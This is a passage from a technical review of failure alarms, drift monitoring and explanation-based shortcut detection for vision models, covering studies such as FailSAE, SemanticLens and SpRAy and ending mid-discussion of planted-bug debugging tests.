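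Stocco and colleagues passed over alarms based on the model's uncertainty, on the grounds that these are often slow and require changes to the model or its training. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) tested two of them in simulated driving. MC-Dropout runs one network several times with random parts switched off. A deep ensemble consists of $M$ copies of the network, each trained from different starting weights. In both cases, disagreement among the outputs serves as the score, for instance through their variance:

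$$u(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(f_m(x)-\bar f(x)\big)^2$$

The ensembles detected most misbehaviours with no false alarms, and they needed few enough copies to run in real time. This removes the objection about speed, though the extra copies still need training. Attribution maps would have to match that result to compete, and ThirdEye's catch rate came with many false alarms. Because the two results come from separate experiments, they don't show how large the difference is. The ensembles were also tested in a simulator, and they might raise false alarms on a real road.

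### Sparse features as the input

A more recent approach replaces the heatmap with the features of a sparse autoencoder. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailSAE*, predict the errors of CLIP, the image-and-text network, when it classifies pictures by choosing the label whose text fits best. Their alarm processes an image as follows:

1. CLIP divides the image into patches and computes a vector for each. FailSAE takes these vectors from the second-to-last layer.
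2. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each vector as 49,152 features, most of them zero.
3. The software averages each feature over the patches, keeps the 300 largest averages and sets the rest to zero.
4. A small network, the prediction head, turns these 300 values into one of four verdicts: correct, wrong on an ordinary image, wrong on a corrupted image, or wrong on an image that an attacker has altered.

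In training, the autoencoder first learns to reconstruct CLIP's activations. The head then learns to predict failures while the autoencoder stays fixed, and finally both train together on failure labels. When the three kinds of error are combined into one category, the AUROC is 0.939 on CIFAR-10, which has tiny pictures in ten classes, and 0.814 on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes.

| Input to the failure predictor | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
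|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's raw activations | 0.776 | 0.682 | 0.646 |
| Sparse features, autoencoder left fixed | 0.821 | 0.734 | 0.702 |
| The image itself (SuperMentor) | 0.917 | 0.806 | 0.776 |
| Sparse features tuned on failures (FailSAE) | 0.939 | 0.856 | 0.814 |

The second row matters most for a claim about explanations. Ordinary sparse features, learned without any knowledge of failures, did worse than SuperMentor, an earlier predictor that uses the image, and overtook it only after Ma and colleagues adjusted them to predict failure. The unadjusted features presumably also had less failure data to learn from, which would account for some of the gap. ORCA, an earlier method that bases its confidence on concepts named by people, did worse still on ImageNet, reaching at best 0.605.

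It is doubtful how well FailSAE would handle kinds of problems missing from its training data. Ma and colleagues made the corrupted training images with speckle noise, blur, spatter and increased colour saturation, and the attacked ones with two known attacks. They built the test set from different pictures by what they call a "similar process", and they report no test on a new kind of corruption. An alarm that has learned how speckle noise affects CLIP might do well on this test but miss a new corruption such as fog.

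The paper also lacks a plain confidence baseline, which would raise an alarm whenever the top label's probability is low. For ImageNet classifiers, *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) reports that this rule predicts errors with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 on ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted pictures. The models and the mix of images differ from FailSAE's, so the numbers don't show which alarm is better, but they make it plausible that a score every classifier already produces would come close to 0.814. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, the same rule reached only 0.55, barely better than chance. Sparse features would be worth trying on ImageNet-A, but Ma and colleagues didn't test them there.

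To check how readable the 49,152 features are, the researchers took the 5% with the strongest average activation and looked at the ten images that activated each one most. Of these features, 25.5% showed a concept consistent with one class, up from 18.6% before the tuning on failures. About three quarters of even the strongest features therefore failed this check, though some of those may still represent a texture or a style that a person could name.

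When CLIP was wrong, fewer of its most active features were specific to particular classes. Of the top 1,000, 703 were class-specific for correct outputs, compared with 586 for errors on ordinary images. This difference may largely be another sign of low confidence, because if few features point to any one class, the classes' scores are probably close together too.

### Unfamiliar images and unreliable features

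Sparse features can also flag unfamiliar inputs without any failure labels. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train one autoencoder on each of several layers of a classifier. For every class $c$ and layer $l$, they store the average feature vector $\mu_{c,l}$ of the training images. A new image gets a predicted class $\hat c$ and feature vectors $z_l$, and its score is their average cosine similarity to that class's stored vectors:

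$$S(x) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l\in L} \frac{z_l\cdot\mu_{\hat c,l}}{\lVert z_l\rVert\,\lVert\mu_{\hat c,l}\rVert}$$

A low score means the image doesn't activate the features typical of the class the model assigned to it. With a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the method separated ImageNet pictures from eight collections of other images with an average AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven rival detectors. With ResNet-50, an older type of network, the margin shrank to 0.003 (0.896 against 0.893).

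On the transformer, most of the gain over that best rival came on textures, handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and COVID-19 images, which are easy cases because they don't look much like ImageNet photographs. The gains were around one point on the two collections hardest to tell apart from ImageNet. This makes the method less appealing for a hospital, where the worrying shift is more likely to be a new scanner than an entirely different kind of image.

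Some of the benefit comes from using earlier layers rather than from sparsity. When Karmacharya and colleagues gave raw activations from earlier layers to a detector that measures the distance to the nearest training images, it improved more than their sparse detector did, although from a lower starting point. The sparse detector stores less because it keeps only one average vector per class and layer. Like any detector of unfamiliar images, it does not directly predict errors.

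Reconstruction error is another possible alarm. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) use it in *Beyond Interpretability* to decide when to stop steering a model (changing its activations while it runs). They amplify the sparse features active in an image and add the resulting change to CLIP's summary of the image. Steering raised accuracy on all nine datasets they tried when they trained a separate autoencoder on unlabelled images from each. A single autoencoder trained on three of the datasets transferred badly to some of the others. Steering with it cut accuracy on photographs of aircraft from 24.9% to 18.6%.

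Their safeguard measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds each image's activations. The measure is the fraction of variance unexplained:

$$\mathrm{FVU}(x) = \frac{\lVert \tilde x - x\rVert^2}{\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2}$$

Here $x$ is CLIP's vector for the image, $\tilde x$ is its reconstruction and $\mu$ is the average vector. If the value is above a threshold, the software skips the steering and uses the original vector. Chatzoudis and colleagues set the threshold without labels, at a high percentile of the values on familiar images. On the aircraft photographs, the gate blocked all steering at the stricter settings, and accuracy returned to 24.9%. On SUN, a collection of scenes, it also avoided a six-point loss. On pictures of food, it prevented a small gain.

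On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, using the gate gave lower accuracy than either no steering or steering every image. At the 90th percentile, the gate allowed steering on 54% of the images and accuracy was 30.4%, compared with 31.6% with no steering and 30.8% with every image steered. The images that the autoencoder rebuilt well were therefore not the ones where steering was safe.

Also, the gate estimates only whether the autoencoder can represent an image, while a failure alarm estimates whether the model's output is right. The gate could therefore miss a shortcut that is common in the training data, such as the chest drain.

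### From single alarms to drift

All of these scores could also help detect gradual change. An engineer stores the scores from a reference period, collects new ones over a recent window, and compares the two distributions. One common measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the shares of images that fall below any given score $s$:

$$D = \max_s \big|F_{\text{reference}}(s) - F_{\text{recent}}(s)\big|$$

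Counting alarms is even simpler. Suppose 5% of images normally exceed the threshold. In a window of 500 independent images, the standard error of that share is about one percentage point, so a rise to 8% would stand out but a rise to 6% would not. With 4,000 images, the standard error falls to about a third of a point, and even a rise to 6% would be noticeable. Consecutive video frames are far from independent, so a camera recording 30 frames a second needs windows with many more images.

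Sparse features allow a more specific comparison, because an engineer can track how often each feature is active. If a "chest drain" feature became active much more often, that would suggest what had changed, which a shift in an overall score doesn't. But testing 49,152 features at the usual 5% level would produce about 2,460 false findings in every window, so each feature needs a much stricter threshold.

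The image experiments described so far provide little evidence about this use. Ma and colleagues and Karmacharya and colleagues scored single images from fixed collections and didn't follow a stream over weeks or months. ThirdEye's one-second windows only smooth out odd frames. A test on such a stream would also need to track accuracy, because a monitor can detect a change that leaves every output the same, as Badea and colleagues showed for activations.

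### Does looking inside the model add anything?

An alarm based on a model's internal state can perform well without adding anything, if the model's outputs already contain the same warning. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested for this in two driving systems. LaneSegNet maps nearby lanes from seven cameras, and VAD plans the car's path for the next three seconds.

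For LaneSegNet, a frame counted as a failure when the predicted lanes were on average more than 0.5 metres from the true ones. For VAD, the main criterion was that the planned path was on average more than two metres from the path a human driver took. The researchers then asked whether error rises when the internal activations look unusual, whether a small network can learn to predict failures from those activations, and whether adding the activations improves a monitor that already has the system's outputs.

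Unusual activations predicted LaneSegNet's failures moderately well, with an AUROC of up to 0.729. For VAD they were nearly useless, at 0.500 and 0.526 on a criterion that also counted collisions. Training a predictor on examples of failure worked much better, but that alone doesn't show that an alarm needs to look inside the model. The researchers then trained the same kind of predictor on information available from outside the model. For LaneSegNet they used properties of the lanes it had drawn, such as their confidence, length and curvature. For VAD they used the planned path, the car's own motion and the driving command.

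| Failure to predict | Internal features | Outputs and vehicle state | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaneSegNet: lanes off by more than 0.5 m | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |
| VAD: path off by more than 2 m | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| VAD: more than 1 m to the side | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| VAD: heading off by more than 10° | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| VAD: within 1 m of a vehicle or pedestrian | 0.705 | 0.703 | not reported |
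| VAD: touches the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

LaneSegNet's second column uses its outputs only. For VAD, the 24 numbers visible from outside predicted most kinds of failure better than 512 internal ones. For LaneSegNet, adding the internal features changed the AUROC by −0.0135 (95% confidence interval −0.035 to 0.008). Retraining with five random seeds gave a change of +0.006, again with an interval that includes zero. When Advani and colleagues instead combined the scores of two separate monitors, the gain of 0.007 was also not distinguishable from zero. Discarding the riskiest 20% of frames left a failure rate of 32.86% without the internal features and 32.78% with them.

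Predicting a path's error from the path itself could be seen as circular, so the audit includes the last two rows. They cover whether a planned path comes near a pedestrian or touches the road boundary, which depends on where the pedestrian and the boundary are. The internal features showed no advantage on these rows, though they might have had one because the outside monitor doesn't have that information.

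A weaker baseline could easily have reversed the conclusion. On the criterion that combined path error with collisions, VAD's internal features scored 0.844. That was better than the car's motion and the command alone (0.753) or the planned path with the command (0.815), but worse than all the outside inputs together (0.900).

A monitor can also score well by following a trivial rule. The driving command alone predicted heading errors with an AUROC of 0.795, because such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. Within sharp curves, where a warning would matter most, every monitor performed close to chance.

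The audit covers only two systems, replays recorded drives instead of letting the planner control a car, and ignores lanes that LaneSegNet missed completely. It also tested latents, which are compressed summaries of the activations, rather than human-readable explanations, so it doesn't show that a heatmap or a named feature would fail the same test. An autoencoder computes its features from the activations, so it can't add information, but it may rearrange what is there into a form that a small predictor can learn from more easily. FailSAE's large advantage over raw activations is consistent with this, although its tuning on failures could also explain the advantage.

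No one has run an equivalent test on FailSAE. It would be simple to train one predictor on CLIP's label scores and another on the same scores plus the sparse features, then compare them on the same images, including kinds of corruption that neither was trained on. A gain whose confidence interval excluded zero would show that the sparse features improve prediction.

Results from robots are more favourable to internal access than those from the two driving systems, which is a reason not to generalise too far from the driving results. *Progress Probes P^2* (2026) compared monitors for networks that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, and found that those using internal features performed best overall. However, it ranked whole monitors, and a monitor can rank first without adding any information to a well-chosen set of outputs.

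### What an alarm is worth when failures are rare

AUROC says nothing about how many alarms are false, because it doesn't depend on how common failures are. Suppose a model processes 100,000 images and gets 1% of them wrong. An alarm catches 95% of the errors and also goes off for 40% of the correct outputs. It then flags 950 of the 1,000 errors and 39,600 of the 99,000 correct outputs. Its precision is

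$$\frac{950}{950+39{,}600} \approx 2.3\%$$

so a reviewer would dismiss about 42 false alarms for every real error. To make half the alarms true at the same catch rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 1%.

A 40% false-alarm rate is in the range of published results. FailSAE's false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate is 32.0% on CIFAR-10 and 64.6% on ImageNet. Ma and colleagues don't state whether "positive" means a failure or a correct output. If it means a failure, the ImageNet figure would give a precision of about 1.5% in this example.

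An alarm with 2.3% precision still has some value. The 59,450 images it doesn't flag contain only 50 errors, or about one in 1,200, compared with one in 100 across all 100,000 images. A hospital could check those images less closely and concentrate on the rest. This saves work only if staff have time to check the other 40,550.

The problem also occurs outside vision. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, a 2026 study of software agents, found that monitors had a precision of 0.06 to 0.25 at realistic failure rates. It recommends using such monitors to rank cases for human review, and reporting how much they improve on a trivial baseline such as the length of the agent's transcript.

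### The cost of explaining every frame

Stocco and colleagues did not report how long ThirdEye takes per frame. It makes 20 noisy copies of each frame, and each copy needs a forward pass through the network and a backward pass for the gradient. If the two passes require about the same computation, explaining a frame takes roughly 40 times as much computation as steering by it, whereas an ensemble of five needs five forward passes. The extra computation may be acceptable for DAVE-2, because the network is small and graphics processors can handle the copies in parallel. It would be harder to justify for a large model on a car's limited hardware.

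Sparse features need no backward pass, but the computation they add depends on how much of the image they cover. Chatzoudis and colleagues process one summary vector per image, which adds less than 0.1% to the computation. FailSAE's autoencoder processes every patch. At this CLIP model's standard size (197 vectors of 768 numbers), multiplying the vectors by a 49,152-column matrix takes about 7.4 billion multiplications. CLIP's vision network needs around 17 billion, so the alarm adds over 40%. Training the autoencoders also takes computation, which Karmacharya and colleagues describe as a possible barrier for very large models.

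Monitors without explanations can be slow too. *ReAP* (2026) lists running times for robot monitors from about 10 to 776 milliseconds, compared with 67 milliseconds for the robot's control network. The slowest monitor takes more than ten times as long as the control network, so it can't check every step without falling behind.

A sensible compromise is to run an alarm that needs little computation on every image and compute explanations only for the images it flags, much as Klaise and colleagues' design produces them on request. The explanations can then help people handle the failures this alarm catches, but they can't reveal any it misses.

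### What readable content could add

This second role may suit explanations better, because an alarm that identifies the problem could be useful even if it is no more accurate. For example, operators could clean a dirty lens, refer an attack to a security team, or get a second opinion on a hard but ordinary picture. FailSAE's four verdicts roughly match such cases, and on ImageNet 73.0% of them were right. But these verdicts come from the prediction head, so a predictor without readable features could also provide them, as SuperMentor does with 72.5% accuracy.

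An explanation-based alarm could also help locate the faulty part of an image. When FailSAE classes an image as attacked, it can slide a mask over the image and check whether covering some region makes the alarm confident that the output is correct. On ImageNet, this recovered the right label in 81.2% of the failures caused by patch attacks, which place a small disruptive patch in the image. The method needs many extra passes per image and works only because the damage is confined to one region. Ma and colleagues also corrected an example by switching off features linked to the wrong label, which is repair rather than monitoring.

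Karmacharya and colleagues try to describe alarms in words. GPT-5.5, a commercial model, gives each feature a short label, such as "spiders on a spider web", based on the training images that activate it most. Across 400 images, the active features' labels fitted familiar images better than unfamiliar ones, particularly in the later layers. GPT-5.5 also judged the fit, so the check shares any blind spots in the labelling. An engineer can infer from a label that doesn't fit that the vision model has represented the image oddly, but not whether that caused an error.

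Grouping alarms by cause might save reviewers the most time. In the base-rate example, a reviewer faces about 40,000 false alarms. If half of them share one harmless cause, such as the black border that a new scanner adds, a readable label could let the reviewer dismiss them together after checking a sample. Neither Ma and colleagues nor Karmacharya and colleagues timed anyone doing this. The alarms also include the 950 real errors, and any that share the harmless-looking label would be dismissed too.

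## How do engineers use explanations to find what a model has wrongly learned?

An engineer examining what a model has learned usually has more time than a reviewer handling an alarm, and can compare explanations of many images. A single attribution map shows only which pixels affected one output, so a highlighted corner could be a fluke. If hundreds of maps highlight the same corner, the model has probably learned something about it.

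### Grouping heatmaps

In 2019, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, turned this idea into a procedure. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really reacting to its questioner's body language. Their procedure, SpRAy (for spectral relevance analysis), works as follows:

1. Software computes an attribution map for every image of a class. The method they used, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the class score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels.
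2. The software shrinks all the maps to the same small size.
3. It links each map to the maps most similar to it and looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them. The eigenvalues of a matrix built from the links suggest how many groups there are.
4. A person looks at images from each group, with their maps, and decides whether the model has a legitimate reason for its output.

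Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to a classifier for PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of photographs. The classifier was an older design that used statistical summaries of small image patches instead of a deep network. Its maps for "horse" fell into four groups. One group highlighted horses with riders, and another highlighted hurdles and similar surroundings. The other two highlighted a line of text near the bottom that named the photograph's source, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. About a fifth of the horse photographs had this text.

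The researchers then used the maps to choose what to edit in some pictures. When they removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a car, it classified the photograph as a horse. These results are stronger evidence than the maps because they would hold even if the maps were unfaithful.

SpRAy doesn't need a list of suspected shortcuts. It compares maps position by position, which works well for a tag that is always in the same place. But chest drains cross different parts of different X-rays, so maps that highlight them might not form a group. The person in step 4 also has to recognise what a group has in common, which is easier for a line of text than for a slight difference in contrast.

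### What images from another hospital add

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found that networks trained to detect COVID-19 in X-rays had learned shortcuts. Early in the pandemic, developers often took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of other patients from another. As in the pneumonia study, a network trained on such a mixture can score well by recognising where an image came from. A hospital that relied on such a network could send infectious patients to an ordinary ward.

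DeGrave and colleagues tested their networks on X-rays from hospitals that had contributed no training images, and performance dropped sharply. The drop could have come from differences in patients or labelling. But the attribution maps often highlighted areas outside the lungs, such as text markers and the edges of the image, which suggested that the networks were relying on those areas.

They also warn that good results on outside data don't rule out a shortcut, because the same shortcut may work at another hospital. For example, if both hospitals X-ray their sickest patients lying down, a model that relies on the patient's position could pass the test. Hospital identifiers and scanner properties are recurring shortcuts in medical imaging, according to the review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (2026). Outside data and explanations are therefore both useful, and neither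 can replace the other.

### Searching a model for unwanted concepts

Inspecting groups of maps takes a person's time for every class, and ImageNet has a thousand classes. Newer methods automate parts of the search:

| Method | What goes in besides the model | What comes out | What a person must still judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticLens | Example images, a CLIP-type network, lists of valid and spurious concepts | The concepts closest to each neuron, and the neuron's importance for a class | Whether the lists are right, and what unmatched neurons represent |
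| Concept circuits | Images for training a sparse network, plus images of the class | Features that affect the class but rarely occur with it | What each feature depicts, and whether relying on it is a fault |
| Token removal | Labelled images with a box around each object | An influence map, and a score for reliance on the area outside the box | Whether that area is really irrelevant |
| Training feature attribution | A test image with its label, and the training images | The most influential training images, with a heatmap on each | What the highlighted regions have in common |

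With SemanticLens, an engineer can search a model's neurons by typing text. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, first find the images that activate a neuron $k$ most strongly and crop each one to the part responsible. They then pass this set of crops, $\mathcal{E}_k$, through CLIP or a similar network $\mathcal{F}$, and use the average output to represent the neuron:

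$$\vartheta_k = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_k|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{E}_k}\mathcal{F}(x)$$

On ImageNet, 30 crops per neuron were enough for the average to stabilize. CLIP represents text and pictures as vectors in the same space, so a search for "watermark" returns the neurons whose vectors are closest to the word's vector.

For an audit, the engineer writes one list of valid concepts and one of spurious concepts. Each neuron then gets a score for each list. The spurious score is

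$$a_k^{\text{spur}} = \max_{v\in V_{\text{spur}}}\big[s(v,\vartheta_k)-s(v_0,\vartheta_k)\big]$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity and $v_0$ is the vector for an empty text. A positive score means that at least one spurious concept fits the neuron better than no description at all. The software also estimates how much each neuron contributes to the class score, since an unwanted concept that the class doesn't use is harmless for that class.

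For the class "ox" in a ResNet-50 network, the audit found neurons for curved horns and rough fur, but also for palm trees, carts and what Dreyer and colleagues label "Indian person". To check whether the last three affected the output, they generated pictures with these features and compared their "ox" scores with those of real ox photographs. With one feature per picture, the scores were easy to tell apart (AUROC above 0.98). With all three together, the AUROC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the model's top five labels for more than half of the pictures. The shortcut is real but fairly weak, because a real ox still scored higher than a picture with all three features 91% of the time.

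Dreyer and colleagues also audited 26 other classes and found partial reliance on spurious or background concepts in every one, such as snow for "shovel". Some of these may not be faults. Snow is reasonable evidence that a long-handled object is a shovel, and relying on it is a problem mainly where people use shovels in other seasons.

SemanticLens is only partly automated, although the paper's abstract describes it as "operating without human input". People write the concept lists and examine any neurons that match nothing on them. In the ox example, the researchers found the neurons for palm trees, people and watermarks through this manual inspection. An audit using only their original list of concepts would have left those neurons unexplained.

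An audit may also miss some of the places where a network stores a concept. The audit of a melanoma classifier found neurons for rulers, plasters and reddened skin, and showed that the classifier used them. Dreyer and colleagues switched off 40 of the 512 neurons in the second-to-last layer because they matched unwanted concepts, then added rulers, plasters and a red tint to clean images. The red tint still lowered accuracy on non-melanoma images by more than 20%, so the network evidently stored that signal elsewhere too. The lack of a matching neuron therefore doesn't show that a model ignores a concept.

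Concept circuits are meant to work without a list of suspects. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, a paper from September 2026, use a rule instead: a feature is suspect if the model relies on it for a class but it rarely occurs with that class. They get the features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to imitate the computation across layers. It turns the input $x^l$ of the processing block in layer $l$ into sparse features $z^l$, and predicts each block's output from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

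$$z^l=\phi(W_{\text{enc}}^l x^l),\qquad \hat y^l=\sum_{l'\le l} W_{\text{dec}}^{l'\to l}z^{l'}$$

Here $\phi$ is a function that keeps most features at zero. The transcoder's weights are the same for every image, so they give a general measure of how strongly a feature $s$ drives a later feature $t$:

$$\hat w_{s\to t}=P(a_s>0,\;a_t>0)\,\Big\langle \sum_l W_{\text{dec}}^{s,l},\,W_{\text{enc}}^{t}\Big\rangle$$

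The inner product measures how well the output of $s$ matches the input that activates $t$. The probability that both are active reduces the weight of links between features that rarely occur together. For a given class, the software picks a feature with a large effect on the class score, then looks for features strongly linked to it but rarely active on images of the class. Chen and colleagues combined images from three collections for this step so that the peculiarities of one collection wouldn't determine what counted as rare.

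In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the rule flagged graffiti as a shortcut for "freight car" and bird feeders as a shortcut for "hummingbird". Earlier research had found both shortcuts, which is encouraging, but two examples don't show how often the rule misses a shortcut or flags something that isn't one.

The researchers also checked whether the links matter to the models' answers. For each of 50 classes, they replaced the ten most important features with their average values. The transformer's accuracy fell from 70% to 44%, and CLIP's fell from 60% to 22%. Replacing random features changed accuracy by at most six percentage points. The circuits contain features the models depend on, but the experiment doesn't test whether the features flagged as spurious are faults.

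Chen and colleagues call a feature "causal" if the model relies on it and it often occurs with the class. This rule would probably miss some serious shortcuts. Chest drains often occur with pneumothorax, for example, so the rule could classify the drain as causal. It could also flag a legitimate but rare sign, such as a throat colour that only some hummingbirds have. Combining several collections would help only if the shortcut is less common in some of them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people still have to interpret the features and that the circuits don't fully capture causal relations.

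### Locating the signal in test and training images

A concept's name doesn't tell an engineer which part of a particular picture affected the output. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, measure this by removing pieces of the image. The transformer they tested turns an image into 196 patch vectors, called tokens. Transformers can process fewer tokens than usual, so the software can leave one out instead of covering it with a grey square. If $\hat y$ is the model's confidence in the correct class and $\hat y_{-k}$ is its confidence without token $k$, the token's influence is

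$$\Delta_k=\hat y-\hat y_{-k}$$

A box around the object then separates the tokens inside from those outside. The main score, M-TSI (for maximum token spuriosity index), compares the most influential token in each set:

$$\text{M-TSI}=\frac{\max_{k\,\in\,\text{outside}}\Delta_k}{\max_{k\,\in\,\text{inside}}\Delta_k}$$

A score above 1 means that the most influential token is outside the box. A second score, A-TSI, uses averages instead of maxima.

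Kang and colleagues computed the scores for nearly 39,000 ImageNet pictures with three transformers of the same design. On images that all three classified correctly, the average M-TSI was 0.64 for a transformer trained on labels, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE. DINO and MAE had both first learned from unlabelled images. Training can therefore change how much a model relies on the background even when the architecture stays the same. In some high-scoring pictures, the influential tokens covered a watermark. In models trained to classify breast masses on mammograms, the researchers used high scores to find images where the influential tokens were outside the breast.

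But a high score often has a more ordinary cause, the small size of the object. The highest-scoring classes among correctly classified images included "ping-pong ball", "puck" and "space bar", whose objects may cover only a token or two. With one token inside the box and 195 outside, the largest value outside would often exceed the value inside even if influence were spread at random. Kang and colleagues conclude that M-TSI is better at detecting spurious correlations for small objects, but this imbalance could explain at least some of the higher scores.

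They also report that correctly classified images generally have lower scores than misclassified ones, but their figures only partly support this. For the transformer trained on labels, the average M-TSI was lower on correctly classified images (0.64 against 0.94), but for objects covering more than 80 tokens it was higher. The average A-TSI was also slightly higher on correctly classified images (0.54 against 0.51). The score therefore shouldn't be used as a general warning of errors without accounting for object size.

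To check the influence maps, the researchers masked the 20 tokens that each method ranked highest. In the transformer trained on labels, confidence fell by an average of 0.20 with their ranking and 0.11 with Grad-CAM's. The comparison favours their method somewhat, because their method also ranks tokens by removing them. The check tests only whether the tokens matter to the model, not whether relying on them is wrong. Kang and colleagues state that they haven't validated the scores against known spurious correlations. In several hundred high-scoring images, they found inconsistent boxes, near-identical classes and people playing the sport in question, as well as tiny objects.

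Removing one token at a time can also miss a signal that is present in many places, as the hospital signal was in the pneumonia study. If a transformer learned such a signal, removing any one token might barely change its confidence, so the influence map would not reveal the problem.

A more basic limit of any heatmap of a test image is that it can't highlight something that isn't in the image. If a pneumothorax classifier misses an untreated patient because there is no chest drain, a heatmap of that X-ray has no drain to mark. Bacha and George (2025) address this in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* by placing the heatmap on the training images instead.

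Their method first looks for training images that affect the model's weights in a similar way to the test image. For a training image $x_i$ and a test image $x_t$, it measures the angle between the gradients of their losses with respect to the weights $\theta$:

$$S(x_i,x_t)=\cos\big(\nabla_\theta \ell(x_i),\,\nabla_\theta \ell(x_t)\big)$$

A high value means that a training step on $x_i$ would also reduce the loss on $x_t$. Training images with a low value pull the model away from the correct answer. The method then computes the gradient of $S$ with respect to the pixels of $x_i$, which shows the parts of the training image that most affect $S$. Bacha and George also tried influence functions, but these tended to select the same unusual or mislabelled training images for many test images.

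The heatmap for a training image can change depending on the test image. For a training image of a person and a dog, the heatmap highlighted the person when the test image showed a person, and the dog when it showed a dog. In another example, a model mistook a sheep for a dog. The training images that contributed most to the error were one of a Dalmatian and one of a dog and a sheep, where the heatmap highlighted the dog.

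To test the method on a known shortcut, Bacha and George added a red square to the training pictures of sheep but not to those of cows. The model learned to use the square and often labelled sheep without one as cows. On a misclassified test picture, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep, which didn't reveal the problem. The new method highlighted the red square in the most influential training image. A bright square that is always in the same corner is an easy case, but the test demonstrates that a map of the test image alone can't show a cue that is missing from that image.

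They also ran a numerical check on 1,000 pairs of training and test images from CIFAR-10. For each pair, they kept only the most influential pixels of the training image, replaced the rest with the dataset average, and took one training step on the result. Keeping the most influential 20% of pixels lowered the loss on the test image by 0.078, while keeping random pixels raised it by 0.083. With 70% of the pixels, the difference was no longer distinguishable from zero. The pairs came from only 50 test images, so the uncertainty is probably larger than the published confidence intervals, which appear to treat the pairs as independent.

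The method needs the training images, which a hospital that buys a finished model usually doesn't have. It also starts from a particular test image, so an engineer who looks only at errors could miss a shortcut that has so far produced correct answers.

### How developers look for bugs

In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) found that developers tend to have this blind spot. They asked 18 machine learning practitioners to decide whether a classifier for ten bird species was ready to deploy. The researchers had planted several faults. For example, every training picture of a Gila woodpecker contained a cactus, and no other training picture did.

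Participants had an hour to use a tool that combined heatmaps, text descriptions of the highlighted features, a search page and a confusion matrix, a table of how often the model mistakes each class for another. They could also see how often the model used a feature across the whole dataset. These figures depended on crowd workers, who described what the heatmaps highlighted.

Two-thirds of the participants succeeded at finding bugs, and the average was 3.5 bugs. A bug counted fully only if the participant also proposed a suitable correction. Participants had some help, because the researchers let them explore freely and then discussed four specific failures with them. The study also had no group without explanations, so it can't show how many bugs people would have found from the pictures and the confusion matrix alone.

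Most participants began with classes that had high error rates. They didn't consider that the model might be right for the wrong reason unless the researchers prompted them, although some noticed such a case by accident. In one planted fault, the model used water to recognise hooded mergansers, which worked because the test pictures also showed water. The horse classifier's reliance on a tag would have been hard to catch for the same reason, since the tag led to correct answers. A simple remedy is to show developers explanations of correct outputs as well as errors. In this study, some participants found hidden faults because the tool displayed the two side by side.

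Explanations also led some participants to the wrong bug. Some assumed that the features highlighted in the heatmaps were good if the model had classified the picture correctly and irrelevant if it hadn't. Others formed a theory from very few images and didn't check it further. One participant decided that the model relied too much on colour for most species, found more pictures that seemed to confirm this, and stopped looking for other faults.

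Participants who had worked most with image models preferred familiar heatmaps, while less experienced ones moved more readily between heatmaps and summaries of the whole dataset. Some of those with little experience found at most one bug because they didn't know where to start. Three experienced participants also found at most one, either because they didn't want to look for bugs in the model's features or because they were interested in a different kind of problem.

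Only half of the participants used the search page, which could test a suspicion by showing whether a feature occurred mainly in pictures with a particular error. Three participants said that searching is especially efficient for people who already know which features tend to cause trouble. One expert wanted to use it on X-rays, where a model might learn to rely on part of a pacemaker. The limited use of search is a concern for SemanticLens, because its text search also depends on someone deciding what to search for.

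## Do explanations reveal a fault that nobody suspected?

An engineer who suspects a particular shortcut can test for it, for example by pasting a hospital tag onto some X-rays and checking whether the outputs change. Explanations would be most valuable when nobody suspects one. Ordinary test scores can miss a shortcut that also works on the test images, as Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) note in *Right for the Wrong Reason*. To test whether explanations do better, researchers plant a fault in a model and see whether the explanations reveal it to someone who doesn't know what it is.

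### Testers who noticed a problem and recommended the model anyway

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) sorts bugs by where they enter the system. Bugs in the training data include spurious signals and wrong labels. Bugs in the model include weights that a coding error has reset to random values. Bugs at test time include images unlike any in the training data.

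One experiment planted a spurious signal by pasting every bird in the training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The resulting network could choose between "bird" and "dog" with 97% accuracy from the backgrounds alone. The attribution maps correctly highlighted the background.

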